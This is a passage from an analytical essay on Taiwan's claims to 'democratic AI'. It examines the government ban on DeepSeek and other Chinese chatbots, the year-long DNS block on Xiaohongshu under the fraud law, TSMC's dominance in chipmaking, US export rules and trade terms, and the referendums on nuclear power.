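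The US government's standards institute, NIST (2025), compared DeepSeek's models with American ones and found that DeepSeek's repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. This is better evidence of a difference between the countries than the bureau's tests. Still, a ratio of four could mean 4 per cent against 1, or 80 against 20, and the institute belongs to a government that wants American models to win. Reporters Without Borders, which campaigns for press freedom, has less of a commercial interest in the result. It tested DeepSeek, Baidu's Ernie and Alibaba's Qwen, and its *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes such models as an instrument of information control.

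The bureau advised the public to avoid these apps, and on 19 November President Lai Ching-te warned that the models collected too much personal data, according to TVBS News' *Taiwan identifies Chinese AI cybersecurity threats* (2025). It was unclear what the findings meant for civil servants. On 17 November the Taipei Times reported that the public sector had banned DeepSeek but not the other four apps. On 20 November it reported that Hou Yi-hsiu, the deputy digital minister, had told legislators that Chinese AI applications were prohibited in all government agencies. Both could be true if officials think the 2019 principles cover every Chinese product, whether or not an order names it, in which case a teacher who used Doubao to write a quiz in October had broken the rules.

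### The developer's choice

Taiwanese developers face a harder problem than civil servants do, because several of the strongest open models for Chinese come from China. Alibaba and DeepSeek publish the weights of many of their models for anyone to download. Alibaba's models were trained on far more Chinese text than the early Llama models on which the science council built TAIDE. A small company with little money for continued pretraining could save a lot by starting from an Alibaba model.

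A company that downloads the model can run it on its own computers, so its users' questions need not go to China. This largely removes the digital ministry's main reason for the ban. The censorship remains because it is in the weights, and a developer would have to find the slanted answers and train them away. It is easy to correct the name of the president but much harder to find every subject on which the model leaves something out, because an omission is not visible in any single answer.

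DeepSeek's models are also much more likely to comply with harmful requests. In NIST's tests, its most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when the testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. *DeepSeek AI 離線下載模型資安測試報告*, a report by Taiwan's National Institute of Cyber Security, advised private companies not to adopt the downloadable version. It also warned them not to decide on cost alone, which suggests that the institute expected the low cost to tempt them. Developers worldwide have been less cautious, and by NIST's count downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000 per cent between January and autumn 2025.

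The institute's advice does not bind private companies, but the ban on public bodies using DeepSeek may affect them indirectly. A company that sells software to public schools would want to know whether the ban covers a Taiwanese product built on DeepSeek's weights. The ministry's notice refers only to DeepSeek's "products", which leaves this unclear, so a cautious supplier would probably choose an American base model.

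The ban creates a tension between the two senses of democratic AI. The invented city in the first section trained Birch, an open model from an authoritarian state, on rules that 80 residents had written. If the ban covers downloaded weights, a Taiwanese city could not do that with DeepSeek, however carefully it had consulted its residents. It would have to use a model like TAIDE or an American one. This would be a small loss while good American weights are available, because the city could train those models on the residents' rules instead. But it would make Taiwan's public sector more dependent on Meta and Google continuing to publish their weights.

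### The Xiaohongshu block

Xiaohongshu is a Chinese platform popular with young people in Taiwan for its recommendations on fashion, food and travel. On 4 December 2025 the interior ministry ordered internet providers to block it for a year. The block used the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that turns a site's name into the numerical address a phone needs to reach it. Providers put Xiaohongshu's name on a list, and their directories stopped returning its address. Anyone who used a different directory, or a virtual private network (VPN) that sent traffic through another country, could still reach it.

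The legal basis was Article 42 of the fraud law. Deputy interior minister Ma Shih-yuan told Focus Taiwan that it lets the authorities order providers to block or restrict websites in an emergency to stop the public being exposed to fraud. He said that Google, Meta, LINE and TikTok had complied with the law, while Xiaohongshu had ignored it. SETN, a Taiwanese broadcaster, reported that in August 2026 Liang Wen-chieh, deputy head of the council that handles relations with China, said the main reason was that the company had not appointed a legal representative in Taiwan. The company had also failed all 15 indicators in a security inspection.

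TikTok's case is the government's best argument that it was enforcing a rule and not punishing companies for being Chinese. TikTok also has a Chinese parent company, but it joined the system and kept its users. However, *Taiwan's Xiaohongshu Ban and the Trilemma of Platform Governance* (Chen, 2025) points out that the government has not published a detailed history of its attempts to reach Xiaohongshu, so outsiders cannot check how often it asked or what it asked for.

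### How much fraud there was

The police linked Xiaohongshu to 950 fraud cases in 2024, with losses of NT$132.9 million, and to 756 cases in the first eleven months of 2025, with losses of NT$114.8 million. Cases therefore fell from about 79 a month to 69, and monthly losses fell slightly, although Taiwan News reported a continuing rise. Chen also describes a sharp rise, apparently because he counts the 2025 losses as part of the 2024 total. Late reports may have raised the 2025 totals, but the figures officials gave on the day do not show a worsening emergency.

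Critics compared Xiaohongshu with Facebook, which ranked first for scams in the digital ministry's own data, according to TVBS News' *Taiwan blocks RedNote despite Facebook leading scams* (2025). Verfassungsblog's *Taiwan’s Xiaohongshu Ban and Freedom of Expression* (2026), by the legal scholars Yinn-ching Lu and Shao-Kai Yang, compares Xiaohongshu's 1,706 cases over two years with 22,015 on Facebook in a single month. Facebook has about 17 million users in Taiwan and Xiaohongshu has three million, so the monthly rate per user would be about fifty times higher on Facebook. The two counts may not be comparable, however, because the 1,706 were police cases, while the Facebook figure comes from a service where people report suspected scams, many of which may have had no victim. A fairer comparison would probably still show a higher rate on Facebook, though the gap might be much smaller.

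Xiaohongshu's failure to answer the police may matter more than the number of scams on it. A platform with few scams that never responds can be harder to deal with than one with many scams that removes them on request. This supports some penalty for Xiaohongshu, but not necessarily a complete block.

Officials say the block on Xiaohongshu worked. According to The Straits Times' *Taiwan says Chinese app Xiaohongshu to remain blocked over fraud* (2026), before-and-after figures for eleven months show that reports of fraud on the app fell by 77.2 per cent and losses by 71.5 per cent. Both would be expected to fall when an app becomes harder to open. The ministry needs more than figures for one app to show that fewer people in Taiwan lost money overall, because swindlers could have moved to Instagram or LINE.

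### Whether the block was lawful and proportionate

The strongest legal objection concerns the length of the block. Lu and Yang doubt that a power to take "necessary measures" in an emergency covers a year-long block. They also apply Taiwan's constitutional test for rules that restrict speech as a side effect. Such a rule must serve a legitimate purpose without aiming to suppress expression, burden speech only incidentally, and leave people other ways to communicate. In their view, the block fails because it stops everyone from seeing harmless posts, and because a shorter suspension with clear conditions would have pressured the company with less harm.

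Their most distinctive point is that Xiaohongshu was one of the few places where young people from the two sides could talk to each other about make-up or a trip to Japan, since mainland users cannot normally reach Facebook or Instagram. Supporters of the block can answer that an app where a hostile state controls one side of the conversation is also a good place for influence. Chen reports that officials worry about the app gradually persuading young people that democracy is not necessarily a better system. But influence is a different reason from fraud, and the fraud law contains no test for it. If influence was the real concern, the government should have made that case openly.

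Politicians made the same complaint more bluntly. According to Chen, Chiang Wan-an, the KMT mayor of Taipei, accused the ruling party of copying the authoritarianism it claims to oppose. A KMT legislator questioned whether the block was proportionate, according to TVBS News' *KMT legislator questions RedNote ban’s proportionality* (2025). Beijing's Taiwan Affairs Office accused Taipei of double standards, in a statement reproduced in Taiwan Security Monitor's *The DPP authorities’ crude ban on Xiaohongshu*. Beijing is badly placed to make that charge because it blocks Facebook for its own citizens, but the KMT's version deserves an answer.

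Ma answered that Taiwan had only put obstacles in users' way, whereas China bans services completely. The difference is real, since people in Taiwan could criticise the block freely and nobody went to prison for using a VPN. But a block that determined users can easily avoid gives them little protection, which weakens the case for it. Chen notes that some people got back in by routing their traffic through China, which Chinese media mockingly called a "digital homecoming". The block probably sent more of those users' data through Chinese networks.

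### Secrecy and speed against deliberation

The digital ministry's notice on DeepSeek does not mention public consultation, and eleven days left little time for one. The nearest thing to public support is the 2024 assembly's view that harmful AI systems should stop operating until they were reviewed, but the participants were not considering Chinese chatbots in government offices.

The Xiaohongshu order has a better claim to democratic backing, because an elected parliament passed the fraud law. The assembly adds less to that backing than its reputation suggests, since none of its published ratings concerned blocking a platform. Tang later listed slowing connections among the assembly's proposals, but that would have been a milder measure than a block.

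In 2022, two years before the assembly, the government proposed a general law on digital platforms, modelled on the European Union's, and dropped it after a public outcry over the powers it would have given officials. Chen argues that the government then turned to narrower laws on subjects such as fraud. Hardly anyone defends fraud, so this was a reasonable way to get something passed. But it meant that the public had no comparable debate about the powers in Article 42 before officials used them against an app with three million users.

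The three arguments for acting without asking the public first are urgency, secret evidence and the danger of interference. The urgency argument is convincing for DeepSeek, because officials had begun to hear about a popular new app and might have used it that week. The decision also concerned the government's own offices, and an employer can usually set rules for its staff without a vote.

Secrecy is a less convincing reason for not publishing the test. The bureau may have intelligence about Chinese companies that it cannot publish without exposing a source, but it tested apps that anyone can download. It could have released most of its questions, the answers and the scores, though it might want to hold some questions back so that the companies cannot prepare for them. A university in Taipei could then repeat the test on Chinese and American models, and the bureau's warning would be more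 persuasive to young people who distrust it.

Interference is a serious problem for open forums. Beijing could organise thousands of accounts to vote in a Polis conversation about Xiaohongshu, and the software would show a large group in favour of lifting the block. This is a reason to choose participants at random, as the digital ministry mostly did in 2024. A hostile state would find it hard to get many of its supporters into a random sample. It could still influence what participants had read beforehand, but it can do the same to voters before an election.

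By the autumn of 2026 the interior ministry could no longer cite urgency, because it had known for a year that its order would expire on 3 December. In August the interior minister, Liu Shyh-fang, said the block could be extended for another year if the company did not respond, according to SETN's *中國小紅書遭封鎖後詐騙數下降80%* (2026). As of mid-November, SETN reported, the government had still not published any conditions for lifting the block, and on 30 November the ministry extended it indefinitely.

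The ministry cited Xiaohongshu's missing representative, missing tax registration and failed security inspection, but did not say whether the app could return if it fixed all three problems. A random sample of citizens could have spent a day on that question. They would not have needed secret intelligence to answer it, only briefings from police, users and constitutional lawyers.

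## Taiwan's chips as a claim to democratic AI

Taiwan keeps DeepSeek out of government offices because it is Chinese, yet the company appears to have trained its latest models on processors made by a Taiwanese company. TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company) makes the chips behind almost every leading AI system, and Taiwan's politicians present this as a contribution to democratic AI. Their claim is only that the hardware comes from a democracy.

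### Design, fabrication and packaging

Nvidia, the American company whose processors most AI developers use, has no chip factories. Its engineers design chips with tens of billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the calculating, and send the designs to TSMC to manufacture. AMD does the same, as do Google and Amazon, which design AI chips for their own data centres.

TSMC makes the chips on thin silicon discs called wafers, adding one patterned layer after another. The industry names each generation of the process after a length, such as 5, 3 or 2 nanometres, though no part of the chip is exactly that size any more. Chips from newer generations do more work with the same electricity. TSMC expects the generation after 2 nanometres to run 10 to 15 per cent faster at the same power, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026).

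In advanced packaging, TSMC mounts the processor beside stacks of fast memory so that data travels only a few millimetres. This matters a great deal for language models because the processor has to read billions of weights from memory to produce each token. TSMC does all its advanced packaging in Asia, so even chips from its Arizona factories have to go to Taiwan, according to Mint's *‘No more wafers’* (2026).

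Rivals find fabrication hard to copy because one stray particle can ruin a chip. In a simple model, the share of chips that work is

*Y* = e^(−*A* × *D*)

where *A* is the chip's area in square centimetres and *D* is the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre. About 65 large AI processors of 8 square centimetres each fit on a standard wafer. If *D* is 0.1, about 45 per cent of them work, or 29 chips. If *D* is 0.2, only 13 do. A competitor with twice as many defects would therefore get fewer than half as many chips from a wafer that costs about the same to process.

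TSMC makes more than 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips, Mint reports, and only Samsung and Intel make any of the rest. Its share of all contract chipmaking, which includes older chips for cars and household appliances, is lower. *What Is Going On with Taiwan Semiconductor Stock on Friday?* (Lahiri, 2026) reports that the research firm Counterpoint put it at 75 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, against about 6.4 per cent for Samsung and 5 per cent for SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. Another research firm, TrendForce, put it at 72.5 per cent in the previous quarter, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, forecast 44 per cent for 2026, using a wider definition of the market that also covers companies manufacturing chips of their own design.

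The figure above 90 per cent matters most for AI. The main exceptions are models that run on processors SMIC makes for the Chinese company Huawei. TSMC's lead could also shrink, since Intel and Samsung both had 2-nanometre products on the market before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). Those chips were for laptops and phones, however, and Counterpoint thinks Samsung must raise the share of its 2-nanometre chips that work before it can win many more orders.

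### "Democracy chips" and the "non-red" supply chain

President Tsai Ing-wen was calling Taiwan's semiconductors "democracy chips" by August 2022, as Bove (2022) reported. Her successor, Lai Ching-te, prefers to talk about a "non-red" supply chain, one that does not depend on Communist-ruled China. In May 2025 he said Taiwan would use its manufacturing strength to connect democracies in such a chain, according to Taiwan Today. Later that month he warned that authoritarian regimes were trying to dominate the chip market through subsidies and control of resources, the Taipei Times reported.

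Lai has also argued that democracy should matter to customers. At a trade show in September 2026 he said that Taiwan had supplied the world reliably "on the foundation of democracy and the rule of law", according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s chip prowess is built on democracy and rule of law* (2026). This is plausible, because Nvidia and its rivals give TSMC their most valuable designs, and independent courts and a free press make it harder for a government to seize or leak them. But the rule of law probably matters more than elections. Singapore also attracts large chip factories, although the same party has governed it since independence.

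In a speech, foreign minister Lin Chia-lung noted that TSMC was founded in 1987, the year martial law ended, and said that democracy and technological innovation in Taiwan had been intertwined ever since, according to Boston Global Forum.

An authoritarian government planned Taiwan's chip industry and democratic governments inherited it, which complicates the pairing of chips with democracy. TSMC began on 21 February 1987 (Hutcheson, 2017, *Semiconductor History being made in the 1980's*), and the government did not lift martial law until July. The industry is older than TSMC. According to a commentary from King's College London, ministers chose to concentrate on precision manufacturing, founded a research institute in 1973 and had it license technology from the American company RCA and train engineers.

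Lin is more convincing about the years since. TSMC's first chief executive, Dykes (1988), told an American audience in *Taiwan Semiconductor Outlook* that the end of martial law and looser controls on newspapers were among the reasons Taiwan's prospects were so good. The company has since prospered under governments of both main parties. That is evidence that democracy suits chipmaking well enough, though it doesn't show that chipmaking needs it.

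### American rules on Taiwanese chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The rules also apply to factories in Taiwan because TSMC uses American equipment and software, and the US government claims authority over chips that foreign companies make with them.

In November 2026 the US Commerce Department extended the rules to Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that it knows will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers,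 which gives roughly 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. That is some ten times as many as the TAIDE team had.

The rule also affects manufacturers directly. When the designer of an advanced chip has its headquarters in China or certain other countries, US officials presume that the chip is restricted, and TSMC and the packaging companies now have fewer ways to prove otherwise. They also need a licence to export restricted chips anywhere unless Washington has approved or authorised the designer. American officials therefore have a large say in whose chips a factory in Tainan can make and ship.

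Taiwan also has its own export controls, and in June 2025 it began requiring Taiwanese companies to get a permit before supplying Huawei and SMIC with sensitive technology. But as of October 2026, exporting AI chips to China without permission was not a crime in Taiwan, so prosecutors had to charge suspected smugglers under other laws. The economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, planned to change that by adding AI servers and the most advanced chips to the list of controlled goods. He said some of the controls would match American ones because Taiwan had "made quite some commitments" in its trade deal with the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China* (2026). He gave no starting date.

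### The trade terms and Pax Silica

Taiwan signed a memorandum on investment with the United States in January 2026 and a trade agreement in February. The two deals set a 15 per cent tariff on Taiwanese goods and gave chips preferential treatment, according to *Taiwan says it is confident of keeping previously agreed tariffs with US* (The Straits Times, 2026). The US Supreme Court has since struck down the legal basis for the tariffs, but Washington is rebuilding them under another law and has proposed the same 15 per cent rate for Taiwan.

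The memorandum commits Taiwanese companies to invest US$250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan's development fund and banks to guarantee up to another US$250 billion of credit, according to the vice-premier, Cheng Li-chun, in UDN's *301關稅15%不疊加、ART與台積電 政院關鍵問答一次看* (2026). In return, if Washington imposes separate tariffs on chips, which it had not done by late November, a chipmaker that builds in the United States could import 2.5 times its capacity there without paying them, according to Kung. For example, a company building a plant for 10,000 wafers a month could ship another 25,000 wafers' worth from Taiwan tariff-free.

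These terms pull production towards the United States. President Trump has accused Taiwan of "stealing" the American chip business. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, was milder in his video message to the September trade show, saying that "concentration without resilience is a vulnerability". TSMC has committed US$265 billion to Arizona, where it broke ground on a fifth factory in December 2026. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said there that America had made less than 2 per cent of the most advanced chips it used, and that the share would rise to 40 and then 50 per cent. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, attributes the expansion to requests from American customers, but tariffs give both sides another reason for it.

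Helberg has also promoted Pax Silica, a grouping the United States formed in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, minerals and AI hardware. James Huang, chairman of Taiwan's trade promotion council, called it a very important alliance for "like-minded, democratic countries" in *Pax Silica could boost Taiwan-Philippines tech ties, Taiwan trade chief says* (2026). That description doesn't fit the membership, because the United Arab Emirates has signed, as Ahmad noted in *India Joins US-Led Pax Silica Coalition To Secure Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2026), while Taiwan has taken part without signing. Taiwan was still a non-signatory participant at the June summit, when there were 24 signatories, according to CNA's *美主導矽盛世倡議成員增至24個 聚焦AI供應鏈安全* (2026).

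American officials sometimes use the language of freedom. When India joined, Helberg spoke of what happens "when free people join forces". At the summit, however, the message was that critical technology must stay with "trusted partners", according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit* (2026). A monarchy can qualify as a trusted partner, but a democracy would not if it shared its chips with Beijing.

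### Who uses the chips, and who decides

Chinese companies may also be using chips made in Taiwan, which weakens the claim that those chips make AI democratic. Singh (2026), in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, reported that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, said in November 2026 he had found that DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies developed their latest models with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. TSMC makes those chips, and American rules bar their export to China. DePue made his claim in a social media post, so it needs checking, but Chinese companies can reach such chips remotely through foreign data centres. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that this remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third a year later.

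The US permits sales to other authoritarian buyers. Most shipments of advanced chips to the Emirates need a licence, but US officials presume they will approve it. Huang told reporters in Manila that Taiwan supported "almost every country in the world" in building sovereign AI. That is a good sales pitch, but it is hard to reconcile with an alliance of democracies.

Making chips also gives nobody a say in what the models that run on them do. A processor runs whatever program it is given, so the chip that produces TAIDE's answer about Taiwan's status could also produce DeepSeek's. Taiwanese voters have no more influence over ChatGPT through TSMC than Dutch voters have through the Dutch machines that TSMC uses. Lai has said that no country can sustain the chip industry alone and that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands supply vital materials and equipment, according to Taiwan News.

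TSMC has some power over who gets its chips, because it can't make enough of them. At the Arizona ceremony Wei joked that he had no more wafers to share, and AMD's chief executive asked him for more when she spoke. But TSMC and the handful of mostly American companies that compete for its capacity decide this by contract, and the Taiwanese public hears about it when TSMC reports its results. In the third quarter of 2026, high-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, brought in 68 per cent of TSMC's revenue, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ* (2026).

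Defenders of the democratic claim can reply that it still matters which state has authority over the factories. If Beijing controlled them, it could decide whether OpenAI or Google received any chips, and voters could not remove the officials responsible. Taiwan can refuse to supply a Chinese military laboratory, its courts can try smugglers, and its parliament can change the laws on exports and smuggling. Together with its allies, Taiwan can slow a rival's progress in AI even if some chips still reach that rival.

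This reply seems right, and it is the best reason to care where the chips come from. But it supports only the claim that democracies can deny hardware to states they distrust, which is narrower than a claim to "democratic AI". Taiwan also has less of this power than its share of production suggests, since the United States writes the most important rules and Taiwan has agreed to match some of them. Moving factories to Arizona would strengthen American control. Many people in Taiwan think such a move is dangerous because they believe the world's dependence on the island's factories, its "silicon shield", helps deter an invasion.

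### Voting on the power supply

The public has had its clearest say over the chip industry's electricity. Chip factories need a large, uninterrupted supply, and demand from data centres is also growing. Taiwan shut its last nuclear reactor, at the Maanshan plant in the south, in May 2025, when its 40-year licence expired. The Democratic Progressive Party had opposed nuclear power since its founding in 1986, while the KMT, which built the plants, generally supported it, according to Global Taiwan Institute's *From “Nuclear-Free Homeland” to Pragmatic Pivot* (2026).

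In August 2025 Taiwan voted on whether to reopen the Maanshan nuclear plant if the regulator found it safe. About 4.3 million people voted yes and 1.5 million voted no. The proposal still failed, because a referendum passes only if a quarter of the electorate, about five million people, votes yes.

The government moved towards a restart anyway. Parliament had already changed the law in May 2025 to let operators apply to renew expired licences. The regulator approved the state power company's restart plan in September 2026, though the economics minister does not expect the plant to run before 2028. The review produced 589 comments (UA.News, *Taiwan regulator approves Maanshan nuclear plant restart plan*), but these may have come mostly from the reviewers themselves. More than 30 civic groups stressed that approving the plan did not permit a restart, and environmental groups dispute the environment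 ministry's view that the restart needs no environmental impact assessment. Business groups wanted the government to go faster because war had pushed up the price of imported gas (Liu 2026, *Taiwan industry seeks nuclear restart and utility relief amid energy costs boom*).

A second referendum, on 28 November 2026, asked whether the government should use nuclear power "to revitalise the economy" and abandon its goal of a "nuclear-free homeland". It passed with about 62 per cent support, according to preliminary results in World Nuclear News' *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy* (2026). The vote coincided with local elections, which probably helped it to clear the threshold. Taiwan's referendum law requires the government to take the steps needed to carry out a policy that voters approve. The AI assemblies imposed no such duty, so the public has had more formal power over the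 electricity that chip factories use than over any AI model or rule. But neither referendum question mentioned chips or AI, and people could vote yes just because they wanted lower bills.

### Land, water and factories abroad

Local people have sometimes influenced where factories go. In October 2023 TSMC dropped a plan to build in Longtan, in the north, after residents protested against the compulsory purchase of their land. They succeeded by making the project more trouble than it was worth, not through a deliberative process. Farmers had less success with water. During the 2021 drought the government stopped irrigating large areas of rice fields and paid compensation, but only asked chipmakers to use less.

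The decision to move production abroad may matter more to Taiwan than any single factory, and the public has had little say in it. The government treats it as the companies' decision. Premier Cho Jung-tai told legislators in October 2026 that the US$250 billion was mainly the industry's own investment and that the state's role was to support it, according to UDN's *美車零關稅還要過兩關 卓揆談台美ART*. He also said he would send both agreements to parliament once Washington had settled its tariffs.

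By December, parliament had still received neither the trade agreement nor the investment memorandum. A legislator, Chiu Chen-chun, asked why the development fund had nevertheless announced US$800 million in August for the first phase of credit. The answer, according to UDN's *半導體赴美投資享2.5倍豁免 經部力爭晶片鏈豁免美關稅*, was that the trade agreement has to go to parliament before it takes effect but the memorandum does not. Cho added that the government has to deliver the memorandum to legislators but does not need their consent. American hearings on the tariffs do not begin until late January 2027, so companies may well have borrowed under the memorandum before parliament sees it.
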